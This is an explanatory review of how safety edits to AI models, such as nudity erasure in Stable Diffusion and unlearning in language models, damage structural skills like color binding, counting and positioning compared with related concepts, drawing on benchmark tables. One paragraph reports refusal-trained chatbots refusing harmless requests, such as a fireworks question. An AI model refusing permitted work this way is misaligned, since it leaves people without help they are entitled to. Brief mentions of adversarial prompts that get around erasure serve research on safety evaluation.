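# Collateral damage from safety edits: structural skills compared with related concepts

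## Safety edits, structural skills and semantic neighbors

A text-to-image model generates pictures from written descriptions. Developers sometimes alter such a model after training to stop it from generating certain things, such as nudity. In *Erasure or Erosion?*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) gave the prompt "a green banana and a brown dog", which has nothing to do with nudity, to models that had been altered to remove nudity. The original model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, drew both objects in the right colors. Several of the altered models left out an object or put a color on the wrong one.

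Cases like this suggest a general claim about safety edits, which are changes to a trained model meant to remove or suppress a harmful or unwanted concept, fact or behavior. The claim is that the collateral damage (the loss of abilities the edit was not meant to affect) falls mainly on structural skills, such as giving each object its own color, counting, and placing objects in relation to one another, while concepts close in meaning to the removed one are largely unharmed. Most people would instead expect removing "cat" from a model to harm its images of tigers more than its ability to count.

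Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024) observe in *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* that earlier evaluations of image models mostly checked whether the unwanted concept was gone and whether the pictures still looked good. Those checks can miss both structural errors, such as a misplaced color, and the loss of related concepts, such as a missing tiger. Developers with limited time for testing need to know which to look for.

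### How the models work

Image generators and language models are built from large collections of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and a safety edit changes some of them afterward.

In Stable Diffusion, the usual test case in image-model research, a text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors (rows of numbers), roughly one per word. A second network starts from random noise in a compressed version of the image. At each step it estimates the noise and subtracts part of it, gradually producing a picture, which a decoder then expands to full size. The words influence the picture through cross-attention, in which each image region draws information from the words of the prompt. The pairing of "green" with "banana" depends on weights, not on an explicit rule. Dai, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically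 Grounded Semantic Surgery*, use 50 noise-removal steps and concentrate their corrections in the early ones, when the layout of objects and the pairing of attributes with objects are still forming.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token has a vector, and the model's layers add corrections to it in turn. Attention blocks bring in information from other tokens, while MLP blocks, made up of thousands of simple units called neurons, add corrections of their own. The model uses the final vector to score every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scalpel and Brush* that if the model always takes the most probable token, an edit to its weights that changes even one choice alters all the text after it. Their model's answers to one class of differential equations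 averaged about 1,100 tokens, so an edit had many more chances to change the text than it would in a one-word answer.

### Four kinds of safety edit

Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer shows particular knowledge, without retraining it from scratch. The developer assembles a forget set of examples the model should lose and a retain set of examples it should keep. The simplest method adjusts the weights until the model does badly on the forget set, and a common refinement also trains it to stay accurate on the retain set. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026), for instance, builds a forget set from 25 facts about the 1986 Challenger disaster. The paper stresses that the task is lopsided, because the facts to forget make a short list while the things to keep include everything else the model knows. Nobody can test all of that, so what a study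 finds about collateral damage depends a good deal on which parts it samples.

In image generators, unlearning is called concept erasure. In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) explain that a model edited to erase cars should ideally stop drawing all cars, including red ones and large ones, but still draw buses and trucks. Some methods train the model further, while others calculate new cross-attention weights directly from a formula. Other methods, including that of Dai and colleagues, leave the weights unchanged and alter the prompt's vectors each time someone uses the model. Strictly speaking, these last methods don't edit the model, but they can produce the same kinds of error, and researchers often test them alongside methods that change weights.

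Refusal training is further training that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) describes a typical version, in which developers train a model on harmful questions paired with refusals. The model is supposed to keep the underlying knowledge. In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) distinguish refusal training, which only teaches the model to avoid certain outputs, from unlearning, which aims to remove the capability.

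Refusals can block harmless requests along with harmful ones. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a user who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display, which might be for a holiday show or for a bomb. Earlier ChatGPT models had learned either to comply fully or to refuse. For GPT-5, OpenAI switched to training based on the safety of the answer, so that the model can give partial help. When a refusal-trained model does worse on harmless questions, it matters whether it declined to answer or answered incorrectly, because only a wrong answer suggests that a skill has suffered.

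Model editing makes a small, targeted change to a model's weights, meant to replace one stored fact with another. According to Koltcov and colleagues, the ROME method traces a fact to MLP weights in the middle layers and overwrites it there with a very simple change to one matrix. Its successor, MEMIT, handles thousands of facts. An edit should have some effects beyond the fact itself. In an example that Rinberg and colleagues repeat from earlier work on editing, a model that accepts that Jack Depp is the son of Johnny Depp should also accept that he is the sibling of Lily-Rose Depp. This kind of change is part of a successful edit and should not be counted as damage.

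Pruning sets selected weights, neurons or weight directions to zero. Orgad, Wei and colleagues used it as a safety edit in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026). They estimated how much each weight contributed to harmful answers, spared the weights that ordinary tasks also needed, and zeroed the highest-scoring of the rest. Removing roughly 0.0005 to 0.001 percent of all weights cut harmful answers sharply. General abilities mostly survived, though instruction following declined the most. In image generators, *ConceptPrune* (2024) similarly removes neurons associated with object categories, art styles or nudity.

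Neither editing nor pruning belongs to safety work alone. Developers prune mainly to make models smaller and cheaper, and they edit weights to repair faults. Results from that work still bear on the claim because the operation is the same. Koltcov and colleagues write both as

W → W + Δ

where W stands for the weights and Δ for the change. In an edit, Δ adds new values at a few chosen places. In pruning, Δ equals −W at the chosen places, so that the sum there is zero. If zeroing weights spoils counting in a model that someone merely wanted to shrink, zeroing weights for safety could spoil it too. The inference has a limit, though. Pruning for size removes the weights that matter least to the model, while editing goes after the ones that matter most to the behavior in question. Compression studies can show that a certain kind of damage is possible, but how often safety edits cause it is something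 only tests of safety edits can settle.

### Structural skills and their look-alikes

A structural skill is an ability to combine parts correctly whatever the parts are. Three such skills recur in the image studies:

- Binding means keeping each attribute attached to its own object, as in the green banana and the brown dog.
- Counting means producing the number of things that the prompt asks for.
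- Relating means getting the arrangement right, so that "a cup to the left of a plate" does not come out as a plate to the left of a cup.

Changing the nouns in any of these cases leaves the skill being tested the same. Language models need such skills too, although the closest counterpart in language model studies is usually the ability to chain several facts or calculation steps.

Attribute leakage is a binding error in which one object's attribute appears on another object. After erasing "couch", Saha and colleagues found that the blue of a requested blue couch appeared on a potted plant. Dai and colleagues give the example of "a blue car next to a dog", which produces a blue dog when the car is erased. In both examples, the misplaced color belonged to the erased object. With that object gone, the word "blue" is still in the prompt but has nothing to describe. An error involving the banana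 and the dog is better evidence that binding in general has suffered, since neither was a target of the edit.

A semantic neighbor is a concept close in meaning to the edited one. Moon and colleagues give Minnie Mouse as a neighbor of Mickey Mouse, and Rinberg and colleagues ask whether a model that has unlearned anthrax still understands flu, vaccines and basic immunology. Researchers do not agree on how to measure closeness. Peleg and colleagues sort questions into 16 tiers, from other facts about the space shuttle Challenger, through the Columbia disaster, to more distant accidents and missions. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025) separates people directly connected to the target from those who only resemble it. When the target is the Italian historian Benedetto Varchi, the second group includes Leonardo Bruni, another Italian historian. Rinberg and colleagues use software to compare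 the text of Wikipedia articles. This method scales to hundreds of thousands of questions but produces some odd neighbors, such as an album of the same name and the blood orange for the herbicide Agent Orange.

When concepts are closely related, it is also hard to say where the target of an edit ends. A developer who erases "vehicle" wants to erase "car" too, and Saha and colleagues count the erasure as a failure if "car" survives. Rinberg and colleagues likewise treat large losses near the target as desirable when unlearning is meant to remove a whole cluster of knowledge. Losses in closely related concepts count as collateral damage only if someone has first decided that those concepts lie outside the target.

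Safety edits are usually expected to damage neighboring concepts because of entanglement, which means that two bodies of knowledge in one model share internal structure. Anthrax and flu, for example, presumably draw on much of the same biology. But Komaei Koma and colleagues also use entanglement to explain why binding breaks, because concepts share the space in which cross-attention operates and pushing one out distorts what the others depend on. Entanglement alone is therefore consistent with damage to either neighbors or binding. Superposition (features overlapping within a layer) and circuits (components that together carry out one computation) are attempts to describe more exactly what the model shares.

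Other questions share only the wording or the grammar of the removed material. For example, if the model has to forget how many seconds after liftoff the Challenger broke apart, Peleg and colleagues also ask it how many seconds after the starting gun Usain Bolt finished the 100 meters, which has the same grammar but an unrelated subject. They also ask for the depth of the Challenger Deep, the deepest known point of the seabed, which shares only a name with the disaster. Chang and Lee (2025), in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, measure grammatical similarity by replacing names and dates with blanks and counting the character changes needed to turn one question into the other. By this measure, "When was J. K. Rowling born?" and "When was Nelson Mandela born?" are practically identical.

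Such questions are easy to misclassify, partly because papers use "syntax" in different senses. Chang and Lee call the questions syntactically similar, while Komaei Koma and colleagues describe broken binding as damage to a model's "generative syntax". Recalling Mandela's birthday requires no more combining of parts than recalling Rowling's does. If a model forgets Mandela's birthday after unlearning Rowling's, the edit may have affected questions of that form. The loss does not show that the model's structural skills have declined, and it is weak evidence about semantic neighbors because Mandela and Rowling are not closely related concepts.

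### The weak form and the strong form

The claim about structural skills combines two claims. The weaker one is that safety edits damage these skills. To support it, a researcher has to test binding, counting or relations in the same model before and after an edit. The earlier test is needed because image generators misplace attributes even without an edit, which is why Saha and colleagues measure leakage against the original model.

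The strong form holds that safety edits damage structural skills more than they damage semantic neighbors. It is much harder to support than the weak form because both kinds of loss must be measured in the same edited model. Edits vary greatly in severity, so if a harsh edit impairs counting in one study and a mild edit spares a neighboring concept such as tigers in another, the two results together are not evidence for the strong form. The weak form could also be true and the strong form false, for example if an edit did some harm to binding but far more to semantic neighbors.

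The two losses must also be on comparable scales, and the choice between absolute and relative drops can decide the result. An absolute drop is the score before the edit minus the score after it. A relative drop is that difference divided by the score before the edit. Rinberg and colleagues report absolute differences in accuracy, while Chang and Lee report relative ones.

Komaei Koma and colleagues report that with MACE, one of the erasure methods they tested, the score for drawing an object in the right color fell from 0.707 to 0.548. The score for placing one object correctly relative to another fell from 0.033 to 0.010.

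| Skill | Before | After | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color | 0.707 | 0.548 | 0.159 | about 22% |
| Position | 0.033 | 0.010 | 0.023 | about 70% |

The position score fell about three times as much as the color score in relative terms, but the color score fell about seven times as much in absolute terms. The original model could hardly place objects, so its position score had almost no room to fall in absolute terms, and a handful of images can change the relative figure considerably.

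Multiple-choice tests, which are common for language models, require a correction for guessing. Blind guessing among four options earns 25 percent, so a model that falls from 75 to 50 percent has lost a third of its score but half of its margin over guessing. An image score with a floor near zero doesn't need this correction.

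## Composition benchmarks after nudity removal in image models

The examples of the green banana and the brown dog come from *Erasure or Erosion?*, the study that gives the claim about structural skills most of its support. Komaei Koma and colleagues applied 17 published methods for removing nudity to Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022, and tested the edited models on two composition benchmarks, T2I-CompBench++ and GenEval. They also used a set of nudity prompts rewritten to remove the nudity, which is the closest the study comes to testing semantic neighbors. The same edited models therefore have scores for both losses that the strong form of the claim compares, the loss of structural skills and the loss of related concepts.

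The paper concludes that methods that remove nudity thoroughly often do serious harm to binding, spatial relations and counting, while methods that preserve composition often fail to remove nudity reliably. This supports the weak form. Whether the numbers also support the strong form depends a good deal on how each benchmark scores images.

### How the methods remove nudity

*eval-unlearn* (Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) follows an earlier survey in listing three main families of erasure methods: fine-tuning, closed-form editing and inference-time intervention. ESD, one of the earliest fine-tuning methods, trains the noise-estimating network to steer away from the concept whenever a prompt names it. UCE and MACE are closed-form methods, which calculate new weights from a formula. SLD works at inference time, steering the image away from nudity during generation.

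Fine-tuning methods vary widely in how drastically they change the model. SPM trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. Scissorhands resets the weights that matter most to the forget set and then retrains the network. EraseDiff trains the network to fail on the forget set and is designed to preserve its performance on everything else.

### How the benchmarks score a picture

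*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) fills simple templates with the names of 80 everyday objects to make 553 prompts, such as "a photo of three giraffes". An object detector then draws a box around each object it finds in the generated image. The number of boxes gives the count, and their centers give the relative position. For color, the software crops the object, grays out the background and uses CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, to choose among 11 colors. Scoring is all or nothing, so a picture with four giraffes instead of three gets zero. The automatic verdicts agreed with human annotators 83 percent of the time, and the annotators agreed with one another 88 percent of the time.

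GenEval's task names can be misleading. Its "colors" task uses prompts with one object and one color, so no color can leak onto a second object. Prompts that give two objects different colors, such as one with a banana and a dog, fall under "attribute binding", on which the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 scores only 0.07.

T2I-CompBench++, by Huang, Duan and colleagues (2023), has eight categories with 300 test prompts each, and its authors generate ten pictures per prompt. Its scores allow partial credit, and the rule differs by category:

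- For color, shape and texture, most prompts pair two objects with two attributes, as in "a green bench and a red car". A question-answering model looks at the picture and receives the questions "a green bench?" and "a red car?". The score is the product of its two probabilities of answering yes.
- For 2D position, a detector compares the centers of the two objects. For 3D position (in front of, behind), the software adds an estimate of depth.
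- For counting, half the credit is for having the right kinds of object and half for having the right number of each. If the prompt is "one pear and three knives" and the picture shows one pear and two knives, the score is 0.75.
- For non-spatial relations, such as one person talking to another, the benchmark uses CLIPScore, which measures how similar CLIP's vector for the picture is to its vector for the prompt.
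- For complex prompts, the score is the average of the attribute, detector and CLIPScore measures.

The product rule magnifies losses. If the probabilities for both objects fall from 0.9 to 0.6, each drops by a third, but the score drops by more than half, from 0.81 to 0.36. The counting rule softens losses, because a model that draws the right objects in the wrong numbers still gets half credit.

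### Missing objects and collapsed models

ESD gives the clearest contrast in the study. After the edit, the model's score fell by 2.4 percent on single-object prompts and by 31.7 percent on two-object prompts. If ESD had only made each object slightly less likely to appear, independently of the other, the two-object score would have fallen by about 5 percent. The edited model can still draw nearly any object alone, but it has trouble putting two in the same picture.

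A two-object prompt such as "a photo of a person and an apple" tests only whether both objects appear. It contains no attribute to bind, no number above one and no relation, so a lower score on these prompts may not be structural damage, even though it looks like it. Missing objects also lower the other scores, because a picture without the apple fails any prompt about the apple's color or its place beside the person. Komaei Koma and colleagues report drops in binding and position, and some of each drop must come from missing objects. Scoring binding only on pictures that contain both objects would separate binding errors from missing objects. GenEval already records whether the objects are present as an intermediate step, so this score would be easy to publish.

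Models edited with ACE and SPM stayed close to the original on most tests, while those edited with EraseDiff and Scissorhands lost most of their ability to draw what a prompt describes. In the paper's sample pictures, EraseDiff and SalUn produce nearly the same scene even when the starting noise changes. A model in that state fails every composition test, but it would also fail a test of drawing tigers or teapots, so its scores can't show whether the edit harmed structural skills in particular. Most of the evidence has to come from methods that did an intermediate amount of damage.

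### Composition against the rewritten prompts

Calculated from the paper's tables, the median relative drop across the 17 methods is about 31 percent for 2D position, 15 percent for color, 12 percent for the rewritten prompts and 5 percent for counting. The drop in position fits the strong form of the claim, but counting, which is also a structural skill, fell less than the rewritten prompts, which test near neighbors. Color fell slightly more than the rewritten prompts, but the difference is too small to support a conclusion. The average score over all eight T2I-CompBench++ categories fell less than the score on the rewritten prompts in 14 of the 17 methods. Taken at face value, these results contradict the strong form of the claim, even though the paper is the claim's main source.

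That result also calls for caution, because a percentage drop means something different on each of these scales. The problem is clearest in the non-spatial category. Komaei Koma and colleagues find that a collapsed model still scores 0.197 there, because almost any picture gets a fairly high CLIPScore. The unedited model scores about 0.308 in the tables of Huang and colleagues, so a model that can no longer follow a prompt seems to have kept nearly two-thirds of its ability. Any average that includes this category understates the damage to composition.

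Averaging the raw scores also hides the damage to 2D position, the most affected skill. The unedited model scores only about 0.12 on it, less than 5 percent of its total across the eight categories, so losing the skill completely would barely change the average.

The rewritten prompts also have weaknesses as a test of neighboring concepts. When the target is "cat", a researcher can test the model on "tiger". Nudity is a state that a person is in, so its closest neighbor is less obvious. It might be swimwear, a marble statue or a medical drawing. The rewritten prompts describe whole scenes, with people, settings and styles, rather than isolating one such concept. A model can therefore do badly on them because it has lost something close to nudity or because it can no longer combine the parts of a scene. The second kind of failure is structural damage, but here it counts as damage to neighbors.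 Some of the scenes may also be close enough to nudity that a developer would be content to lose them. A set of prompts graded by closeness to the target would be better, and studies that erase ordinary objects have used such sets.

### How much of this could be chance

Komaei Koma and colleagues give no error bars, but anyone can estimate them for GenEval, where each picture simply passes or fails. If a share p of n pictures pass, the standard error of that share is

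√( p(1 − p) / n )

GenEval's prompt counts are in its paper, along with the rule of four pictures per prompt. With that paper's own scores for the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4, the calculation gives:

| Task | Prompts | Pictures | Score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 80 | 320 | 0.98 | 0.008 |
| Two objects | 99 | 396 | 0.36 | 0.024 |
| Counting | 80 | 320 | 0.35 | 0.027 |
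| Colors | 94 | 376 | 0.73 | 0.023 |
| Position | 100 | 400 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| Attribute binding | 100 | 400 | 0.07 | 0.013 |

The same calculation gives a standard error of 0.008 for the overall score. Ghosh and colleagues measured a standard deviation of about 0.01 across random seeds, so the estimate is roughly right.

GenEval's position scores are weak evidence of damage from an edit. Komaei Koma and colleagues measured the unedited model at 0.033, which is about 13 successes in 400 pictures. An edited model that scores 0.020 has 8. If the edit had changed nothing, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 38 percent of the time. MACE scores 0.010, or 4 successes, and a split at least as uneven as 13 to 4 would occur about 5 percent of the time. However, Ghosh and colleagues measured the unedited model at 0.01, so the two measurements of that model differ by as much as the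 apparent drop from MACE.

The two-object results are less likely to be due to chance. UCE's drop on this task is about 2.5 times the standard error of the difference, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in 80 comparisons. One such gap would be unsurprising among the 102 comparisons here (17 methods on six tasks). But chance is an unlikely explanation because many methods score lower on the two-object task, some by much more than UCE.

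These calculations treat every picture as independent, but the four pictures from one prompt tend to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, the 396 two-object pictures would carry no more information than 99, which would double the standard error. But the edited and unedited models face the same prompts, so a hard prompt lowers both scores, and the difference between them varies less than the separate scores suggest. Published averages don't allow either correction. Repeating the test with more seeds would help and is feasible, since *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) used 20 seeds for each of 100 prompts in a human check of nudity removal.

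T2I-CompBench++ has 3,000 pictures per category, so chance affects its scores less. Its 2D position score fell 31 percent from 0.12, which is more than four standard errors if the pictures are independent. The position loss therefore looks real, though GenEval provides hardly any support for it.

Scores for the same unedited model also vary between studies, and generating more pictures wouldn't fix this. Komaei Koma and colleagues score it at 0.326 for shape, while Huang and colleagues published 0.358. That 9 percent gap is larger than the median loss in counting. The likely causes are differences in software and sampling settings. Comparing scores before and after an edit within one study avoids most of this error, but small percentage changes from different studies are not worth comparing.

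### A second group's results

In *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) tested many of the same methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, again after nudity removal. Like Moon and colleagues, they object to the usual checks on edited models, here CLIPScore and FID, a measure of how closely a batch of generated pictures resembles real ones. DES, which retrains the text encoder, improved FID from the original model's 17.23 to 16.23, but its compositional scores fell.

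Eight edited models went through both GenEval and T2I-CompBench++. One of them, SAGE, is the group's own attempt to prevent the damage. These are the median relative drops for the other seven, calculated from the published tables:

| Benchmark | Skill | Median drop |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval | Two objects | 41% |
| GenEval | Counting | 26% |
| GenEval | Color of one object | 6% |
| GenEval | Single object | 2% |
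| T2I-CompBench++ | 2D position | 36% |
| T2I-CompBench++ | Color of two objects | 22% |
| T2I-CompBench++ | Texture | 17% |
| T2I-CompBench++ | Counting | 16% |
| T2I-CompBench++ | 3D position | 13% |
| T2I-CompBench++ | Shape | 8% |
| T2I-CompBench++ | Non-spatial relations | 3% |

The T2I-CompBench++ scores have only two decimals, so the figure for position, which starts from 0.11, is rough. Yousaf and colleagues left out GenEval's position and attribute binding tasks because the unedited model does so badly on them.

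The pattern matches the first study quite well. Single-object performance is largely preserved, two-object performance drops, and 2D position drops more than color, which drops more than counting. This is about as strong as independent support for the weak form could be on this model.

The two studies agree less about individual methods. On GenEval's one-object color task, the score after editing with MACE fell to 0.548 in Komaei Koma and colleagues' tests and to 0.364 in Yousaf and colleagues' tests, from starting scores only 0.03 apart. The gap between the final scores is about five standard errors. Yousaf and colleagues used publicly released versions of the edited models where they could, and the most likely explanation is that the two groups tested different versions or settings of MACE. Either paper's ranking of methods may therefore not hold for other versions or settings.

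The measured damage to color from AdvUnlearn, which retrains the text encoder against prompts designed to get around the edit, depends heavily on how the task is worded. Its GenEval color score barely changed, from 73.4 to 72.9 percent, while its T2I-CompBench++ color score fell by about half, from 0.37 to 0.19. The edited model can still generate a yellow carrot, but it fails when the prompt has two objects with two colors. This could be a binding failure, but its two-object score also fell by 41 percent, so missing objects could account for much of the loss.

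A third benchmark in the same paper, TIFA, covers ordinary content as well as composition. It turns each of its 4,081 prompts into about six questions, which a vision-language model answers from the generated image. The median drop across the seven edited models was 7 percent on counting questions, 9 percent on both spatial and animal questions, and 15 percent on food questions. DES lost 13 points on food but only about one on spatial relations. Food has no special connection to nudity or composition, so neither side of the argument would have predicted that it would have the largest drop.

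TIFA may understate the damage to structural skills. Two-thirds of its questions have two possible answers, so a model can pass many of them by chance. The unedited model scores only 52.9 percent on spatial questions, which leaves little room for a drop, whereas it scores 84.1 percent on food questions.

Percentage drops are hard to compare across benchmarks. Counting scores for the same seven edited models fell 26 percent on GenEval, 16 percent on T2I-CompBench++ and 7 percent on TIFA. The drop on the rewritten prompts was 12 percent, so whether counting suffers more or less than a near neighbor depends on the benchmark. Converting the scores to a common scale of difficulty might help, but it would not fix the comparison, because one side mixes neighbor damage with structural damage.

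### Erasure strength and composition

The trade-off that Komaei Koma and colleagues describe fits the methods at the extremes. SPM kept composition intact, but it leaves most of the nudity in place, so it was unlikely to damage much else. Yousaf and colleagues ran a test on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which is very similar to version 1.4. A nudity detector found 851 exposed body parts in the original model's pictures, 704 in SPM's, 105 in ESD's and 21 in SalUn's.

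The relationship is much weaker between the extremes. The next table shows the drop in GenEval score alongside the attack success rate, which is the share of prompts that still produce nudity, averaged over five sets of explicit or adversarial prompts.

| Method | Attack success | GenEval loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 67.6% | – |
| SLD | 59.8% | 4% |
| SafeCLIP | 38.1% | 36% |
| SafeR-CLIP | 35.1% | 35% |
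| RECE | 18.1% | 8% |
| MACE | 7.4% | 41% |
| STEREO | 2.5% | 23% |
| SAGE | 1.2% | 2% |
| DES | 1.0% | 7% |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.4% | 11% |

Composition losses don't grow toward the bottom of the table, where erasure is stronger. Excluding SAGE again, the rank correlation between the two columns is 0.02, which is effectively no relationship. Eight methods are too few to measure a correlation precisely, but they are enough to show that stronger erasure doesn't always damage composition more. SafeCLIP, for example, is weak at removing nudity but still damages composition badly.

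SAGE starts from DES and adds two terms to the training objective. Yousaf and colleagues noticed that safety edits to the text encoder crowd the vectors for harmless prompts together and change which prompts are closest. One new term penalizes the crowding, and the other preserves the relative distances between similar prompts. On TIFA, the unedited model scores 76.3 and DES scores 71.6. Adding the first term alone raises the DES score to 74.5, the second alone to 76.0, and both together to 75.4, while attack success stays below 2 percent throughout. The method's designers produced this result themselves with a single random seed, and it applies only to edits of the text encoder. Still, it suggests that much of the compositional damage comes from how developers train these edits and isn't necessary for removing nudity.

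### Newer models

The GenEval and T2I-CompBench++ results above all come from removing one concept, nudity, from one old model, Stable Diffusion 1.4. That model composes poorly even before editing, with an overall GenEval score of 0.42. *RAISE* (2026), a method that refines a picture over several rounds, reaches 0.94 overall and 100 percent on two-object prompts. An edit might do less harm to a model that composes this well, or it might do damage that Stable Diffusion 1.4 is too weak to show.

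Yousaf and colleagues tested AlignGuard on Stable Diffusion 2.1 using the TIFA benchmark. The overall score fell from 79.1 to 75.9. Counting rose slightly, from 69.7 to 70.8, while questions about activities had the largest drop among the bigger categories. But AlignGuard still let 36.5 percent of attacks through, so the edit was fairly mild.

Erasure methods developed for Stable Diffusion often remove a concept only partly from FLUX, a more recent image generator. According to *EraseAnything++* (2026), this is because FLUX has no separate cross-attention layers, which many older methods edit, and relies on a different text encoder, T5. The encoder may also affect collateral damage. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) reports overlapping text vectors for nine of ten concepts in the CLIP encoders of SDXL, a 2023 version of Stable Diffusion, but no measurable overlap for any of five concepts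 in FLUX's T5 encoder.

Several 2026 studies have removed concepts from these newer models and measured the side effects with CLIPScore. In *Uni-AdaVD* (2026), a nudity detector registers 460 detections for the original FLUX, 375 after ESD and 162 after UCE. ESD removes less than a fifth of the detections and UCE removes about two-thirds, but their CLIPScores are almost the same, at 26.07 and 26.09, down from 26.75 for the original. CLIPScore does reflect severe damage in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026), where pruning lowers the average for Stable Diffusion 3 from 25.4 to about 15.2. But FLUX could have the finer damage that GenEval detects in the older model without any change in its CLIPScore.

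Two other studies are more relevant to the question. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) finds that UCE lowers FLUX's accuracy on objects it was meant to keep by an average of 23.9 percent, so a newer architecture doesn't by itself protect other concepts. *Mosaic* (2026) introduces a benchmark that requires a model to erase several concepts from one crowded scene and keep the rest. This task requires composed pictures, but the benchmark doesn't score binding, counting and position separately.

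Repeating Komaei Koma and colleagues' work with Stable Diffusion 3 would be more informative than testing more methods on the old model. Huang and colleagues give Stable Diffusion 3 a score of 0.32 on 2D position, compared with 0.12 for version 1.4. Losing a third of the 0.32 score would mean a drop of about 0.1, which is large enough to measure properly.

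## Tests of related objects and attribute leakage in image models

Several groups have erased ordinary objects and art styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then prompted the edited models for related concepts. They chose these targets because nudity has no obvious semantic neighbor, whereas "cup" and "cat" have many, and software can check whether a wine glass or a tiger appears in a picture. Their results are the most direct test of the idea that erasing a concept leaves its semantic neighbors largely unharmed.

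### Losses among concepts to keep

The largest of these tests is the Side Effect Evaluation benchmark (SEE), which Saha and colleagues built from 79 everyday objects. A prompt can name the object alone ("car") or add a size, a color or a material, or any combination of them ("small red wooden car"). Each attribute has three possible values or can be left out, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 prompts per object, or 5,056 in all. The group tested six erasure methods: UCE, MACE, SPM, ESD, AdvUnlearn and RECE, a closed-form method similar to UCE. They generated four pictures per prompt and used CLIP and three question-answering models to check what was in them.

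If the target is "cup", the model should lose every kind of cup and keep everything else. Before editing, CLIP detected the requested concept in 92 percent of the images of concepts the model should keep. After editing, the rate fell to 67 percent with UCE, 58 percent with RECE and 53 to 55 percent with the other four methods. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 gave similar results.

Saha and colleagues measured how close each concept was to the target in two ways. The first is cosine similarity, which measures how closely the directions of CLIP's text vectors for the two concepts match. The second is edit distance, the number of attributes one must add, remove or swap to turn one description into the other. By both measures, erasure did the most damage to the concepts closest to the target. Erasing "cup", for example, reduced accuracy on "wine glass" from 91 percent to between 41 and 47 percent,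 depending on the method.

The same methods often failed to remove things they should have removed. When the target was a whole category, such as "vehicle", prompts for its members still produced vehicles more than 90 percent of the time. In eight of the 11 categories, the figure was roughly 80 percent or higher for every method. Closeness in meaning therefore doesn't guarantee damage. Cars remained after the removal of "vehicle", a very closely related concept, even though removing "cup" also removed wine glasses.

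The checks in SEE were probably lenient about attributes. The unedited model scored 92 percent on prompts with up to three attributes, but on GenEval the same model gives a single object the right color only 73 percent of the time. The losses on SEE are therefore probably mostly missing or unrecognizable objects rather than wrong colors.

### Attribute leakage

SEE also tests binding. Its prompts ask for an image of the target with an attribute and a second object without one, such as a blue couch and a potted plant. If "couch" is the target, an ideal edit removes the couch and leaves the plant its usual color. The checkers look for the attribute on each object separately.

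These are CLIP's results. The last two rows come from Dai and colleagues, who ran the same test on an earlier method called Semantic Surgery and on HGSS, their extension of it. Both methods alter the prompt's vectors and leave the weights unchanged.

| Method | Attribute on target | Attribute on other object |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92% | 35% |
| UCE | 32% | 52% |
| RECE | 24% | 57% |
| MACE | 29% | 59% |
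| AdvUnlearn | 28% | 60% |
| ESD | 33% | 61% |
| SPM | 33% | 61% |
| Semantic Surgery | 80% | 82% |
| HGSS | 41% | 38% |

With the six methods in SEE, leakage rose by 17 to 26 percentage points. A picture counts as a leak only if the second object is present and has the wrong attribute, so a missing object can cause a leak to go uncounted but is never counted as one. Leakage is therefore a more direct measure of binding than the color scores in GenEval and T2I-CompBench++, which also fall when an object is missing.

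The 35 percent starting rate is high mainly because of size. The unedited model's second object already matched the size word 55 percent of the time, since almost any donut can count as large. Color is a cleaner test. The second object matched the color word 20 percent of the time before editing and 46 to 50 percent afterward in the four methods for which Saha and colleagues give a breakdown. They report that size leaks most, which is true of the final rates, but color matches increased most in three of the four methods.

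But all of these prompts name the erased object, so the result doesn't show that the edited model would confuse the colors of two other objects, such as a banana and a dog. A useful control would be to give the unedited model the same prompt without the word "couch". If it also made the plant blue, the leak would be the model's normal response to a stray adjective.

One example suggests that stray adjectives don't fully explain the leakage. After UCE erased "couch", prompts for a large couch and a donut still produced a large couch 65 percent of the time, yet the share of pictures with a large donut rose from 32 to 74 percent. If every picture without a large couch had a large donut, and the rest leaked no more often than before the edit, the total would be about 58 percent at most. The remaining 16 points must come from pictures that still contain the large couch. But this is only one pair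 of objects, and because the attribute is size, a donut may look larger only because the edit shrank or distorted the couch beside it.

Semantic Surgery had the highest leakage rate, 82 percent, although it changes none of the model's weights. It subtracts a direction for the target from the whole prompt, without tracking which noun "blue" describes. The model can still bind colors to objects when the edit is switched off, so a high leakage rate doesn't prove that a model has lost that skill.

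HGSS brought the leakage rate down to 38 percent, close to the original model's 35. It uses WordNet, a database that arranges words by category, to decide which words in the prompt refer to the target. Then, during the early noise-removal steps, it adjusts the prompt's vectors so that each remaining attribute attends to the same part of the image as its noun. Better word selection alone cut leakage from 82 to 42 percent, while the binding adjustment alone cut it only to 72, so most of the leakage in this family of methods came from imprecise edits.

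### Similar objects, artists and pairs

Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, introduced a benchmark called EraseBench, with more than 100 concepts and at least ten prompts for each. It covers four kinds of relation:

- Visual similarity, such as tigers, lynxes and cheetahs when the target is "cat".
- Artistic style, such as Paul Cézanne when the target is Vincent van Gogh.
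- Subset and superset, which in practice mostly means members of the same category, such as guppies and clownfish when the target is "goldfish".
- Binomial pairs, which people often name together, such as lock and key or sun and moon.

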